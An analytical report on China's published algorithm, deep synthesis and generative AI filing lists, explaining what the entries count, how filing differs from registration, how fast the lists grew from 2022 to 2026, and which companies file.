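# What China's published algorithm and generative AI filing lists reveal over time

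## What do the filing lists contain, and what does one entry count?

Since August 2022, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, has published lists of algorithms and AI services whose providers have completed a mandatory procedure called filing (备案, bei'an). Three separate lists cover recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" algorithms (which generate or alter text, images, sound and video), and generative AI services. Analysts use them as a rough census of China's public-facing AI. Fortune's *China's big tech built some of the world's most powerful algorithms* (2022) reported that when the first list came out, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China knew of no other country with a public list like it.

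The number of entries in the filing lists doesn't equal the number of companies or models, because one company can have dozens of entries, one model can have three, and two famous models can share a single entry.

### Who has to file

The filing requirement applies to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". In *AI合规实务文章系列(一)*, the lawyers 王 and 杨 quote a CAC definition that covers forums, blogs, chat groups, short video, livestreaming and mini-programs, plus any other service that gives the public a channel for expression or can move people to act together. They advise companies to assume that anything offering information to the public may qualify. Pi, Li and Singh (2026) find in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* that in practice the requirement covers all public-facing AI services, including foreign-developed ones.

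### Recommendation algorithms: the first thirty entries

The rule behind the first list, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), took effect on 1 March 2022. These recommendation provisions name five types of algorithm: those that generate content, push personalised content, rank and select, search and filter, or dispatch (such as matching riders to food orders). A provider must file within ten working days of starting the service, so an entry under this rule normally describes something already running. If the papers are complete, the regulator has thirty working days to issue a number and publish the entry.

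Digital Policy Alert's *Published Algorithm List in the Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* dates the first batch to 12 August 2022. Its annex, *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）* (2022), is a table of thirty rows, with columns for the serial number, the algorithm's name and category, the company, the product, the main use, the filing number and remarks. Seventeen of the thirty algorithms are for pushing personalised content, four for ranking, four for searching or filtering, three for dispatching and two for generating content.

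The microblogging platform Weibo has two of the thirty rows, one for the algorithm that fills each user's feed and one for its "hot search" chart. According to its row, the chart ranks topics by users' search, discussion and sharing data. Its filing number is 110108077222703220015. The annex has no key to the numbers, but judging by the pattern across the rows, this one probably consists of a Beijing area code (110108), a company identifier (07722270), a 3 for ranking, the year (22) and a serial number (0015). The number for Weibo's feed algorithm has the same first fourteen digits, followed by a 2, apparently for personalised push.

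Each row counts one algorithmic function of one legal entity. ByteDance has a single row for the recommendation algorithm behind three apps, including the short-video service Douyin. Baidu has three rows, one each for its trending chart, its search engine and the filter that screens users' posts. The lists show Tmall, Taobao, DingTalk and Cainiao as four unrelated firms, although all belong to Alibaba.

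The registry's website had a slightly longer disclosure for each row, usually one page. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found that these disclosures contained almost no meaningful detail. Weibo's page explained that the hot search score is the sum of search, discussion and dissemination popularity, multiplied by an interaction rate, which an outsider could have roughly guessed. Some companies give a little more detail on their own sites. Youku, a video platform, says in its *优酷算法推荐服务公示* that its recommendation algorithm uses gender, age, region, and viewing and search records.

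Companies give the regulator much more information than the lists publish. Sheehan and Du inferred from screenshots in the registry's user manual that companies must name the datasets behind a model, declare any use of biometric data and upload a security self-assessment. Pi and colleagues add that the forms also ask for each product's monthly active users. The published lists would be a much better guide to the industry if they included this figure, but they give each app one row regardless of how many users it has.

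### Deep synthesis algorithms

The second rule, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), took effect on 10 January 2023. Its examples of deep synthesis include question answering, voice conversion, face swapping, image repair and 3D reconstruction. 王 and 杨 point out that deep synthesis legally falls under the content-generating type in the earlier recommendation provisions, but that the CAC publishes these filings separately. The two generative rows in the August 2022 batch predate this split. One was a tool for restyling users' photos and videos in the Kuaishou app, and the other was only DingTalk's speech-to-text function.

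The CAC has issued this list in numbered batches since June 2023, and Han Kun Law Offices' *新法规目录* (2026) records the sixteenth on 12 March 2026. The rule requires filings from service providers, which offer the tool to users, and from technical supporters, which supply the underlying technology. A company that is both files twice.

### Generative AI services

The third rule, the Cyberspace Administration of China's (CAC's) *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), usually called the Interim Measures, took effect on 15 August 2023. It covers services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Its text requires a security assessment and the same algorithm filing as before, but in practice the CAC added a second, much harder procedure.

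The best description of the filing process is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk that draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024. The original algorithm filing is relatively easy and largely a formality. For the generative AI filing, the company gives officials test accounts and may have to retune the model several times before the regulator is satisfied. According to *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the Guangzhou municipal government's guide for local companies, the provincial office tests the model first and the national CAC then reviews the result. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed contradicted one another on some details, including who starts the process, and the procedure was still changing.

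No company formally fails the tests. A company that does not satisfy the testers adjusts its model and tries again, possibly for a long time, and the CAC publishes only the successes. An entry on the generative AI list therefore indicates much more work by the company and the state than an entry on the deep synthesis list.

The filing numbers also look different. An education company's mathematics model has the number Beijing-MathGPT-20231016, which seems to consist of a place, a name and a date. Some models from centrally owned state enterprises have ZhongYangQiYe ("central enterprise") instead of a place, so a count by province can miss them.

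By late 2026, notices from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) also labelled particular kinds of service. The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports 133 new filings, a total that includes three services that run on the phone itself and one that offers "human-like interaction". The "human-like interaction" label corresponds to a separate set of measures in force since July 2026. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) explains that those measures cover sustained emotional interaction with a simulated personality, such as an AI companion, but not ordinary customer service bots or work assistants.

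### Filing and registration

Many companies build apps on somebody else's model rather than developing their own. If the app directly calls a model that has already completed its filing, through a programming interface (API) or other means, the company goes through a lighter procedure called registration (登记, dengji) at a local CAC office. According to the Guangzhou guide, registration requires no security assessment report, and the app receives an "online number" instead of a filing number.

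English-language sources often use "filing" and "registration" interchangeably. In April 2025, several outlets reported that 346 generative AI services had completed filing. TechNode's *China approves 346 generative AI services under national registration scheme* (2025) called this registration throughout. CGTN's *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025) used "registered" in the headline and "filed" in the first sentence. China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) kept the terms apart. Researchers mix the terms too. Pi and colleagues use "registration" for both procedures but explain the difference in a footnote.

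Combining registrations and filings without disclosing it can badly distort a total. At the end of October 2026, the CAC counted 1,245 filings and 955 registrations, so the combined total is about 77% larger than the number of filings alone.

### Why the lists do not add up

The newer procedure did not replace the older one, so a public chatbot typically goes through both. Chinese lawyers call this "dual filing" (双备案制). Baidu's Ernie model, for example, has three records, though most people would call it one AI system. Bit Wise found two algorithm filings for it, one as service provider for the consumer app and website and one as technical supporter for business customers. China Daily noted that Ernie Bot is also on the generative AI list.

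The same product can also have entries on the recommendation list. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, give the example of a product that combines generative AI with a search algorithm and a ranking algorithm. The search and ranking parts each need their own algorithm filing, in addition to the filing for the generative part.

Double listing probably also explains why published counts differ for DeepSeek, the developer of the R1 model. Pi and colleagues, who use the categories of the algorithm filings, find two entries, while Trivium China, which combines the deep synthesis and generative AI lists, finds three. Two algorithm filings and one generative AI filing would produce both counts, although neither source states this breakdown.

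Adding up the lists gives the number of procedures completed, which could be higher or lower than the number of distinct products. Double listing raises the total, while a row that covers several apps, like ByteDance's in the first batch, counts them only once. It is hard to tell how large either effect is without matching names, companies and apps record by record.

### The Trivium and ChinaTalk datasets

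Such matching is hard because the CAC issues the algorithm lists as Word documents with no search function, as Pi and colleagues describe. Anyone who wants to analyse the lists has to compile the files by hand. Much of the English-language commentary relies on two such compilations.

Schaefer built the first, for Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*. It contains 3,739 records current to April 2025, with 3,234 from the deep synthesis list and 505 from the generative AI list. The CAC's data include each record's number, approval date, name, owner and province. Some records also have a short description, the associated app, and whether the tool serves businesses or consumers. Schaefer added the sector, any parent company and any ties to the state.

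The added columns are less reliable than the originals. DeepSeek's model assigned each record one sector, and Schaefer reviewed 500 of the records and found the results fairly good but imperfect. The state ties come from bulk queries against official databases. She verified only a sample of them and expects some false positives. They also include small minority stakes held by state funds. She warns of a few duplicates, and the accompanying text has at least one error: it gives a total of 75 for the three state telecom operators, but their individual figures (41, 38 and 6) sum to 85. Small errors like these hardly affect a claim about Beijing's share of the total, but could easily affect one about a sector with ten records.

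The second compilation is by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab. Her ChinaTalk article, *China's AI Landscape*, uses more than 6,000 records, current to November 2025. She too leaves out the recommendation list. She divides the generative AI records into models that a company developed, by training or fine-tuning, and models that it only deployed. She writes that the data are not perfectly clean and may have gaps. Her generative AI records build partly on Trivium's, so agreement between the two datasets about the period before April 2025 is not independent confirmation.

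Trivium has 505 generative AI records for April 2025, but the CAC reported only 346 filings as of 31 March. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* dates the CAC's notice to 8 April. The difference of 159 records is unexplained.

Local registrations most likely explain the gap. According to the Guangzhou guide, the CAC publishes filing numbers and online numbers at the same web address, so someone compiling a list from that page would probably collect both. Qian's category of deployed models also looks much like the apps that register. Confirming this would require the CAC's registration count for the end of March 2025, but press reports of the notice gave only the filings. Duplicates, or filings that provincial offices announced in early April, could account for part of the gap. For filings alone, 346 is the safer number.

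### What an entry leaves out

Most new versions of a model do not appear in the lists. Qian found that the lists record model families, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry, and Alibaba's many Qwen models appear only as "Qwen". The recommendation provisions require companies to report changes to their filed information within ten working days. But Qian found that only a few developers refiled for model updates, all of them in 2022 and 2023, and the CAC's notice for September and October 2026 mentions only one changed filing. According to Pi and colleagues, DeepSeek's first algorithm entry dates from the June 2024 batch, seven months before the release that made the company famous, so someone watching only for new entries would have missed that release.

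The lists leave out some classes of system because the Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Qian places companies' internal tools, non-public research such as military work, and overseas operations outside the filing system. The boundary is unclear for business software, and some of Bit Wise's sources suggested that the CAC had included products meant only for enterprise customers.

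The lists also omit models that have not filed. Bit Wise cites an estimate by the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr that only about 45% of the 305 models it counted in China in May 2024 had completed the procedure. Sixty of the 305 came from academic institutions, which may never have intended to launch them publicly. Some of the rest may have been waiting, and others operated without filing. In July 2024, according to 王 and 杨, officials in Chongqing ordered several websites to stop offering generative AI without the required assessment and filing.

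Anyone who adds up successive batches will also keep counting services that have closed, unless they track cancellations separately. A provider has twenty working days to cancel its filing after ending a service.

Finally, the recorded dates lag behind the work. Qian puts the usual wait at two to five months for a newly developed model and two to three for a deployed one. Since a developer has to finish the model before submitting it, she treats the dates as roughly three months late. In her data, deployments jumped about three months after DeepSeek released R1, and newly developed models about six months after, as one would expect if companies had rushed to respond and then queued for review.

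## How fast have the lists grown since 2022?

The generative AI list grew from 64 filings in December 2023 to 1,245 at the end of October 2026. It added about 20 filings a month in 2024, 37 a month in 2025 and 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. Local registrations grew more slowly at first, but since July 2026 more new services have registered locally than filed. The deep synthesis list is much longer, with more than six times as many records as the generative AI list in Trivium China's data for April 2025. Its growth is harder to measure, because the size of many batches has to be inferred.

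### Generative AI filings and registrations

The CAC has issued regular notices about the generative AI list since April 2025, at first every quarter and then every two months. For the earlier period, Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025) gives three totals from a CAC report on 2024. The March 2025 total comes from China Daily, and the June total from MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025). The August figures come from the China Internet Network Information Center's *生成式人工智能应用发展报告（2025）* (2025). The 1 November figures come from the law firm Bird & Bird's newsletter *China TMT*, and the year-end figures from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

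For 2026, Digital Policy Alert gives the February totals. The business news outlet Yicai reported the June totals in *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and the August totals in *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The October totals come directly from the Cyberspace Administration of China.

Each rate in the table is the number added since the previous total, divided by the months in between. Asterisks mark calculated totals.

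| As of | Total filings | New filings per month | Total registrations | New registrations per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – | – | – |
| August 2024 | 188 | 124 ÷ 8 = 15.5 | – | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 114 ÷ 4 = 28.5 | 105* | – |
| 31 March 2025 | 346 | 44 ÷ 3 = 14.7 | – | – |
| 30 June 2025 | 439 | 93 ÷ 3 = 31.0 | 233 | 128 ÷ 6 = 21.3 |
| 31 August 2025 | 538 | 99 ÷ 2 = 49.5 | 263 | 30 ÷ 2 = 15.0 |
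| 1 November 2025 | 611 | 73 ÷ 2 = 36.5 | 306 | 43 ÷ 2 = 21.5 |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 137 ÷ 2 = 68.5 | 435 | 129 ÷ 2 = 64.5 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 48 ÷ 2 = 24.0 | 481 | 46 ÷ 2 = 23.0 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868* | 72 ÷ 2 = 36.0 | 530* | 49 ÷ 2 = 24.5 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 120 ÷ 2 = 60.0 | 598 | 68 ÷ 2 = 34.0 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 124 ÷ 2 = 62.0 | 731 | 133 ÷ 2 = 66.5 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 133 ÷ 2 = 66.5 | 955 | 224 ÷ 2 = 112.0 |

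The April 2026 totals are the February totals plus the 72 filings and 49 registrations that Digital Policy Alert reports for March and April. They must be right, or very nearly right, because adding the new entries for May and June gives exactly the published June totals. The figure of 105 registrations at the end of 2024 is the 435 at the end of 2025 minus the 330 that MLex reports for 2025.

Bird & Bird report 35 new registrations for September and October 2025, but the total rose by 43, from 263 to 306. The cause is unclear, but the difference is too small to matter for the trend.

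The two-month rates vary widely. The annualized rate fell from 822 new filings in November and December 2025 to 288 in the next two months. Filings also slowed at the start of 2025, so the slowdown may be seasonal, perhaps because officials clear applications in December and then break for the Lunar New Year. Longer periods are a better guide. The list added 238 filings in 2024, 446 in 2025 and 497 in the first ten months of 2026. Growth is slowing in percentage terms, though, with the total rising by 148% in 2025 and by 66% in those ten months.

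### Registrations overtake filings

Local offices completed more registrations than the CAC completed filings in July and August 2026, by 133 to 124, and in September and October, by 224 to 133. Filings had outnumbered registrations in each of the six two-month periods before July, although only by 48 to 46 in January and February 2026. Registrations made up 26% of the combined total at the end of 2024, 37% at the end of 2025 and 43% at the end of October 2026.

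Registrations may also have outpaced filings in early 2025, if they account for the 159 extra generative AI records in Trivium's dataset. This fits the table, where total registrations rose from 105 at the end of 2024 to 233 at the end of June 2025. If all 159 records are registrations, the first quarter of 2025 added 54 registrations and 44 filings.

Registration is for apps that call somebody else's filed model, so the simplest reading of the 2026 figures is that a growing share of new public services reuse existing models. That is plausible, but the timing of one local office's paperwork could explain much of the sudden jump in the autumn. Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) links to a report of Beijing adding 106 registrations at once, at about the time of the national notice. If all of these belong to September and October, Beijing accounts for 47% of the national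 figure.

Some registrations may also come from apps that were already online. The CAC requires these apps to display the name of the model they use, along with either the model's filing number or the app's own online number, which gives operators of unregistered apps a reason to register. But the CAC's April 2025 notice already included this requirement, so it can't by itself explain a jump in the autumn of 2026.

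### The surge after DeepSeek-R1

Qian found two jumps after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The first, in deployments, came in roughly April, and the second, in newly developed models, came in roughly July.

The official count of filings fits the July date well. New filings averaged 14.7 a month in the first quarter of 2025, 31 in the second, and 49.5 in July and August, then fell to 36.5 in September and October. According to Cui, Zhang Guangyao of the CAC's network technology management bureau said on 30 July that more than 490 models had completed filing. The total at the end of June was 439, so the CAC must have completed at least 52 filings in July, which leaves at most 47 for August.

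The evidence on deployments is less detailed, because the registration totals cover the first half of 2025 as a single period. Local offices completed 128 registrations in those six months, more than in all previous months combined, and then slowed to 15 a month in July and August. If Trivium's 159 extra records are registrations, the rate was 18 a month in the first quarter and about 25 in the second. Registrations would then have risen in the spring, as Qian found, but the increase would be small.

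Qian compiled her data from the same lists that the CAC counts, so the two should agree on timing. The 2026 figures give some reason to doubt that DeepSeek caused the rise. Filings rose again that year, from 24 a month in January and February to 62 a month in July and August, a year and a half after R1. A slow winter followed by a busy summer may be normal for this list. November and December 2025 were also busier than the supposed DeepSeek peak.

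Filings fell back in the autumn of 2025 but kept rising in the autumn of 2026, so the increase in the summer of 2025 looks temporary. DeepSeek probably accounts for some of it, but two years of figures are too few to separate its effect from an ordinary seasonal pattern.

The number of people using generative AI more than doubled in those months, while filings rose by 45%. CNNIC put the number of users at 249 million in December 2024 and 515 million in June 2025.

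### Deep synthesis batches

A timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Published Fifth CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* (2024) lists the dates of all nineteen batches. Feng's *China approves 487 deepfake algorithms* (2024) gives the sizes of five of them. A dash in the last column means neither source gives the batch's size.

| Batch | Date | Days since previous batch | Algorithms |
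|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 June 2023 | – | 41 |
| 2 | 1 September 2023 | 73 | – |
| 3 | 5 January 2024 | 126 | – |
| 4 | 18 February 2024 | 44 | 266 |
| 5 | 11 April 2024 | 53 | 394 |
| 6 | 12 June 2024 | 62 | 492 |
| 7 | 5 August 2024 | 54 | 487 |
| 8 | 1 November 2024 | 88 | – |
| 9 | 20 December 2024 | 49 | – |
| 10 | 12 March 2025 | 82 | – |
| 11 | 19 May 2025 | 68 | – |
| 12 | 14 July 2025 | 56 | – |
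| 13 | 11 September 2025 | 59 | – |
| 14 | 6 November 2025 | 56 | – |
| 15 | 7 January 2026 | 62 | – |
| 16 | 12 March 2026 | 64 | – |
| 17 | 6 May 2026 | 55 | – |
| 18 | 17 July 2026 | 72 | – |
| 19 | 30 October 2026 | 105 | – |

According to Feng, every batch up to the sixth was larger than the one before. Cai Peng, a partner at the Zhong Lun law firm, told Feng that this reflected a clearer workflow between the regulator and applicants, in a process that took roughly two months. Part of the early growth therefore came from officials handling applications more efficiently rather than from companies building more tools.

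Trivium China estimated in spring 2025 that the CAC was approving 250 to 300 new records a month across the deep synthesis and generative AI lists combined. We can check this estimate for three periods using the lists' known sizes and the two big datasets.

The estimate holds from February to August 2024. Batches five to seven added 1,373 algorithms (394 + 492 + 487) in 169 days, or about 247 a month. Generative AI filings added about 15 more a month, for a total of about 263.

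For August 2024 to March 2025, the batch sizes have to come from subtraction:

- Trivium's 3,234 deep synthesis records should cover the first ten batches, since the eleventh came out in May 2025. The five batches of known size contain 1,680 algorithms, which leaves 1,554 for batches two, three, eight, nine and ten.
- Batches two and three must each have been larger than 41 and smaller than 266, and the third larger than the second. Together they had between 85 and 529 algorithms.
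- That leaves between 1,025 and 1,469 for batches eight to ten, which the CAC published over 219 days. The rate was therefore about 140 to 200 a month.
- Trivium has 505 generative AI records, and 188 filings already existed in August 2024. The generative AI list can have added at most 317 records in about seven months, or 45 a month.

If Trivium's compilation is nearly complete, the two lists together grew by at most about 250 records a month in this period, and probably by fewer.

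The only way to estimate growth over the rest of 2025 is to compare the two datasets. Qian's has more than 6,000 records, at least 2,261 more than Trivium's. If each dataset runs up to the latest deep synthesis batch at the time (12 March 2025 for Trivium's and 6 November 2025 for Qian's), the lists grew by at least 288 records a month. This figure is rough because a different person compiled each dataset, and both warn of errors.

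Trivium's range is therefore about right for mid-2024 and most of 2025, but it looks somewhat high for the months just before Trivium published it. It is a reasonable rule of thumb for that period, though not suitable for detecting a change of pace.

It is hard to tell much about 2026 from the dates alone. The nineteenth batch came 105 days after the eighteenth, the longest wait since the winter of 2023–24. The waits between the eleventh and eighteenth batches were all between 55 and 72 days. A long wait could mean a slower regulator, fewer applications or just one larger batch.

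### Recommendation algorithms

Trivium's and Qian's datasets leave out the recommendation list, so neither has a later total to compare with the thirty entries of August 2022. A later total could be counted from the CAC's own batch files. Until someone does that, any statement about the growth of "China's algorithm filings" that relies on these datasets is about generative tools.

### Closed services stay in the totals

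The CAC's 2026 totals are running sums of additions. For filings, the additions account exactly for the growth from 748 at the end of 2025 to 988 at the end of June (748 + 48 + 72 + 120), then to 1,112 (988 + 124) and 1,245 (1,112 + 133). Registrations follow the same pattern, growing from 598 to 731 (598 + 133) and then to 955 (731 + 224).

The published totals are no lower than these sums, so the CAC probably doesn't subtract services that have closed. The only other explanation is that no filed service closed in ten months, which is unlikely in a young industry with hundreds of competing products. The CAC's notice for September and October 2026 mentions no removals.

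The total of 1,245 therefore counts every generative AI service that has ever completed a filing, and the number still operating is probably lower. If one in ten of the 748 services filed by the end of 2025 had since shut down, for example, about 1,170 would remain, but the CAC's total would still be 1,245. Shutdowns don't affect the monthly rates, which count only additions.

The deep synthesis batches have the same flaw. The seventh batch's figure of 487, for example, counts only newly filed algorithms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* (2024).

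Adding up every generative AI notice would probably count ten services twice. Digital Policy Alert lists two extra notices in 2026, one on 15 July for seven services and one on 23 September for three mobile services. The CAC's regular figures for July–August and September–October also include seven and three phone-based services, respectively, which are probably the same ones.

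## Which companies file, and how do incumbents compare with startups?

By April 2025, about 2,000 companies had generative AI tools on the lists, and most probably had only one or two records. The big internet platforms have the most records because they have many subsidiaries and apps to put AI into. The startups with the best-known models have very few. DeepSeek, for example, has three, compared with 66 for Alibaba. Most filers are private. Companies with some tie to the state hold about 22% of the records, and foreign companies hold about 0.5%.

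### How many companies file

The 3,739 records that Trivium China compiled contain 2,353 different company names. Many of these companies are subsidiaries of the same groups, so Schaefer rounds the number down to about 2,000, an admitted guess.

Only about 650 of these companies have a tool for other businesses, which outside developers use through an API. The data contain 1,104 such records under 730 names, and Schaefer again lowers the count to allow for subsidiaries. Consumer tools often run on top of these business tools. For example, a face-swapping app may use another developer's image model. Schaefer reasons that a company doing serious technical work will probably sell access to it, while a company with only a consumer app may have put an interface on somebody else's model. She therefore considers the 650 more likely to be developing advanced models.

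This works better for ruling companies out than for identifying the strong ones. Qian finds that almost all frontier developers file a fairly even mix of business and consumer tools, so the 650 companies probably include most of the serious developers. But they probably also include many others, because any company can make small changes to a freely available model and sell access to the result. Schaefer suspects that most of the 971 records with "large model" in their names came about this way.

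The startup 01.AI is a counterexample, because its shift to business tools came with more reliance on another company's model. According to Qian, it began with mostly consumer services and has moved towards business customers since early 2025, mainly by using DeepSeek to build their workflows.

The lists also leave out tools that a developer builds for a single business client, so a capable company with no public product may not appear. Among companies with public-facing tools, 650 is best read as a rough upper limit on the number doing advanced work, and the real number is probably much lower.

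Other counts of Chinese AI companies are much higher. The state broadcaster CCTV put the number at more than 6,200 in January 2026, according to the industry newsletter *网信产业动态周报* (2026), which doesn't define an AI company. Yicai Global's *Almost One Sixth of World's AI Firms Are Chinese, Report Says* gives a similar figure of 6,003 from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. The institute's worldwide list of AI "unicorns" (private companies worth over a billion dollars) includes makers of AI chips and self-driving systems, so its definition is much wider than generative AI.

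Dividing 2,000 by 6,200 does not give the share of China's AI companies that have filed. A chip designer counts as an AI company but may have nothing to file. The companies with records include IKEA and the dairy company Mengniu, which few people would call AI companies. The two figures are also nine months apart.

### Company rankings

Trivium China gives record counts for twenty technology companies, combining each company's subsidiaries. The division into startups and established companies is added here.

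| Company | Records, April 2025 | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba and Ant | 66 | Established |
| Tencent | 52 | Established |
| NetEase | 37 | Established |
| Inspur | 28 | Established |
| Baidu | 24 | Established |
| ByteDance | 20 | Established |
| SenseTime | 19 | Established |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 14 | Startup |
| Kingsoft | 11 | Established |
| iFlytek | 10 | Established |
| Huawei | 10 | Established |
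| JD | 9 | Established |
| Baichuan | 9 | Startup |
| Hikvision | 8 | Established |
| MiniMax | 5 | Startup |
| Meituan | 5 | Established |
| Kuaishou | 4 | Established |
| 01.AI | 4 | Startup |
| DeepSeek | 3 | Startup |
| Moonshot | 3 | Startup |

The six startups have 38 records between them, well below Alibaba's total. But all twenty companies together have only 341 of the 3,739 records, or about 9%, and Alibaba has less than 2%. The other 3,398 records belong to nearly 2,000 companies, an average of fewer than two each.

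The table covers only selected technology firms, so it isn't a true top twenty. Trivium China separately reports 41 records for China Mobile and 38 for China Telecom, which would put both state operators above NetEase if the figures are right. The Australian design company Canva has five records, as many as MiniMax.

Alibaba's total is high partly because its subsidiaries file separately. Schaefer's examples include:

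- a large model for logistics, from the delivery subsidiary Cainiao
- a customer service chatbot on the shopping site Tmall
- a helper bot for restaurants on the food delivery platform Ele.me
- a tool in the workplace app DingTalk that writes minutes from the audio of video calls
- two records from the research arm, Damo Academy, one for a multi-purpose model and one for an algorithm that generates dance videos.

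Alibaba's dance video generator adds as much to its filing total as its multi-purpose model does. In the August 2024 batch alone, Feng found a DingTalk tool for drafting documents and a Damo Academy tool that makes images and video for corporate clients. New versions of Qwen normally add nothing to the total. Alibaba could therefore raise its count by putting chatbots into more of its apps, but probably not by releasing a much better Qwen.

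NetEase has 37 records for its many spin-off apps, although Schaefer knows of nothing particularly revolutionary in its AI work. She considers DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and 01.AI much more innovative, though they have only three to five records each.

The counts are also a poor guide to market share. *网信产业动态周报* also reports a Microsoft estimate that DeepSeek had 89% of China's AI market. Microsoft used data from its own products, which may not represent China well, but even a small fraction of 89% would be far above DeepSeek's share of the records, which is less than 0.1%.

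### What platforms and startups file

The large platforms mostly file tools that fit their existing businesses. In Qian's data, Alibaba has the widest range and emphasizes online shopping, while Tencent concentrates on entertainment. ByteDance has added AI to its workplace app Lark and its short-video app Douyin. The platforms also file some standalone products, such as ByteDance's Doubao chatbot and Alibaba's Quark browser. Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent all offer tools for generating virtual humans. Qian takes this as a sign that they expect to make money from artificial hosts in livestreamed shopping.

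Startups have no older platforms to add AI to, so their filings are narrower. Most cover general-purpose models or a single field such as healthcare or finance. The clearest examples are DeepSeek and Moonshot, which filed large general-purpose models for generating text. Qian points out that even most frontier developers instead file tools for particular commercial uses.

A platform company with a shopping site, a delivery service and an office app has to file the AI features in all of them, regardless of what research it does. Its broader filings are therefore good evidence of where it expects to use AI, but they only weakly indicate how it divides its research effort and don't show that it is less interested in frontier models.

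Alibaba was the first major company to launch generative AI services, in 2022. The filing number of Tmall's chatbot fits this date, since the digits that appear to give the year are 22. Zhipu and MiniMax filed nearly a year before other startups, and most of the remaining frontier developers filed in mid to late 2024.

Qian attributes the early start of Zhipu and MiniMax to technical readiness and skill in dealing with regulators. A simpler explanation for at least part of it is that they are older companies. Zhipu was founded in 2019 and MiniMax in 2021, while DeepSeek and Moonshot were founded in 2023.

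She also says the state may have coordinated an influx of developers in mid-2023. The new rules could explain the influx without any coordination, because they arrived around then and gave developers with existing products a procedure to complete.

New filings from frontier developers slowed in 2025. Qian thinks these companies had established their main models and turned to improving them, and the lists mostly don't record such improvements. This is plausible, but a developer that had stopped making progress would show the same slowdown in filings.

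At least some of the growth in the filing list comes from established businesses adding AI to what they already sell. The 93 services added between April and June 2025 included some from the delivery company SF Express, the phone and car maker Xiaomi and a subsidiary of Douyin, according to MLex (2025).

### State-linked companies

About 834 of the 3,739 records, or 22%, belong to an organisation with ties to the state. Trivium China uses a broad definition, under which any one of these is enough:

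- full state ownership, under the national or a local state assets commission
- control by another state agency, such as the Ministry of Public Security
- status as a state-backed research body, such as the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- investment from a university under state control
- affiliation with a state media organisation
- mixed ownership, where a state company or investment fund holds shares alongside private investors.

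Mixed ownership makes the 22% hard to interpret. A startup with a small investment from a local innovation fund counts as much as the oil company PetroChina. But Schaefer classes Huawei and ByteDance as private, and expects some readers to disagree.

Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry* (2025) wrongly says that state-owned enterprises account for approximately 22% of the registered tools. Their share must be lower, because the 22% also includes universities' companies, research institutes, state media and private companies with minority state shareholders.

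Qian concludes that private companies have led both the development and the deployment of models since 2023, with state organisations in a secondary role. Trivium's data support this conclusion. Trivium identified state ties in 22% of the records, even counting small state shareholdings, and a stricter definition would lower that share. The two datasets overlap, but only very large classification errors could reverse the private majority.

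The two authors also agree that most state-owned enterprises are mainly users of AI in their own industries. China Mobile, Huawei and iFlytek helped PetroChina with Kunlun, its model for the oil and gas industry. The electricity company State Grid announced that it would use DeepSeek to improve its own model, Guangming. Schaefer makes an exception for China Mobile, which developed a general-purpose model, Jiutian. The state-affiliated deployments in Qian's data include seven customer service assistants at state-controlled banks and five medical assistants at public hospitals.

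Schaefer and Qian differ somewhat on research institutes. Schaefer thinks state-backed laboratories are doing cutting-edge work. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates have at least 30 records, including the Zidong Taichu model, and Pengcheng National Laboratory has a model with 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). Qian agrees that some laboratories build general-purpose models, but finds that more build specialised ones, such as CivilGPT from Tongji University's civil engineering college. Both descriptions can be true, and the lists contain no performance data for judging how close the laboratories are to the frontier.

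How large the state's role looks also depends on what each source counts. Qian credits China Mobile with three models, China Telecom with five and Inspur, which she classes as state-owned, with seven. Trivium's figures are 41, 38 and 28, which reverses the ranking. Trivium counts every record on both lists, including small tools such as China Mobile's ringtone generator, while Qian counts models.

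Neither dataset measures how much the state influences private filers. For example, a private company in the Ningxia region filed a chatbot that uses government data to answer questions about social security and housing funds. The filing counts as private under any ownership test, although the chatbot provides a public service.

WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of who owns leading Chinese AI companies, describes the boom as controlled by founders, financed by big technology companies and in places funded by the state, often all at once. DeepSeek's founder, for example, holds 81.6% of its Chinese company. "Private-led" is therefore a fair description of the companies that file, but it gives little information about who funds them.

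### Foreign companies

Trivium China found 13 foreign multinationals with 19 records between them in April 2025, or 0.5% of the total. Canva had five, Amazon and Samsung had two each, and ten others had one each. The true number may be slightly higher, because Schaefer did not investigate ownership in depth and could have missed joint ventures. Grammarly, for example, seems to have a record through a local consulting firm.

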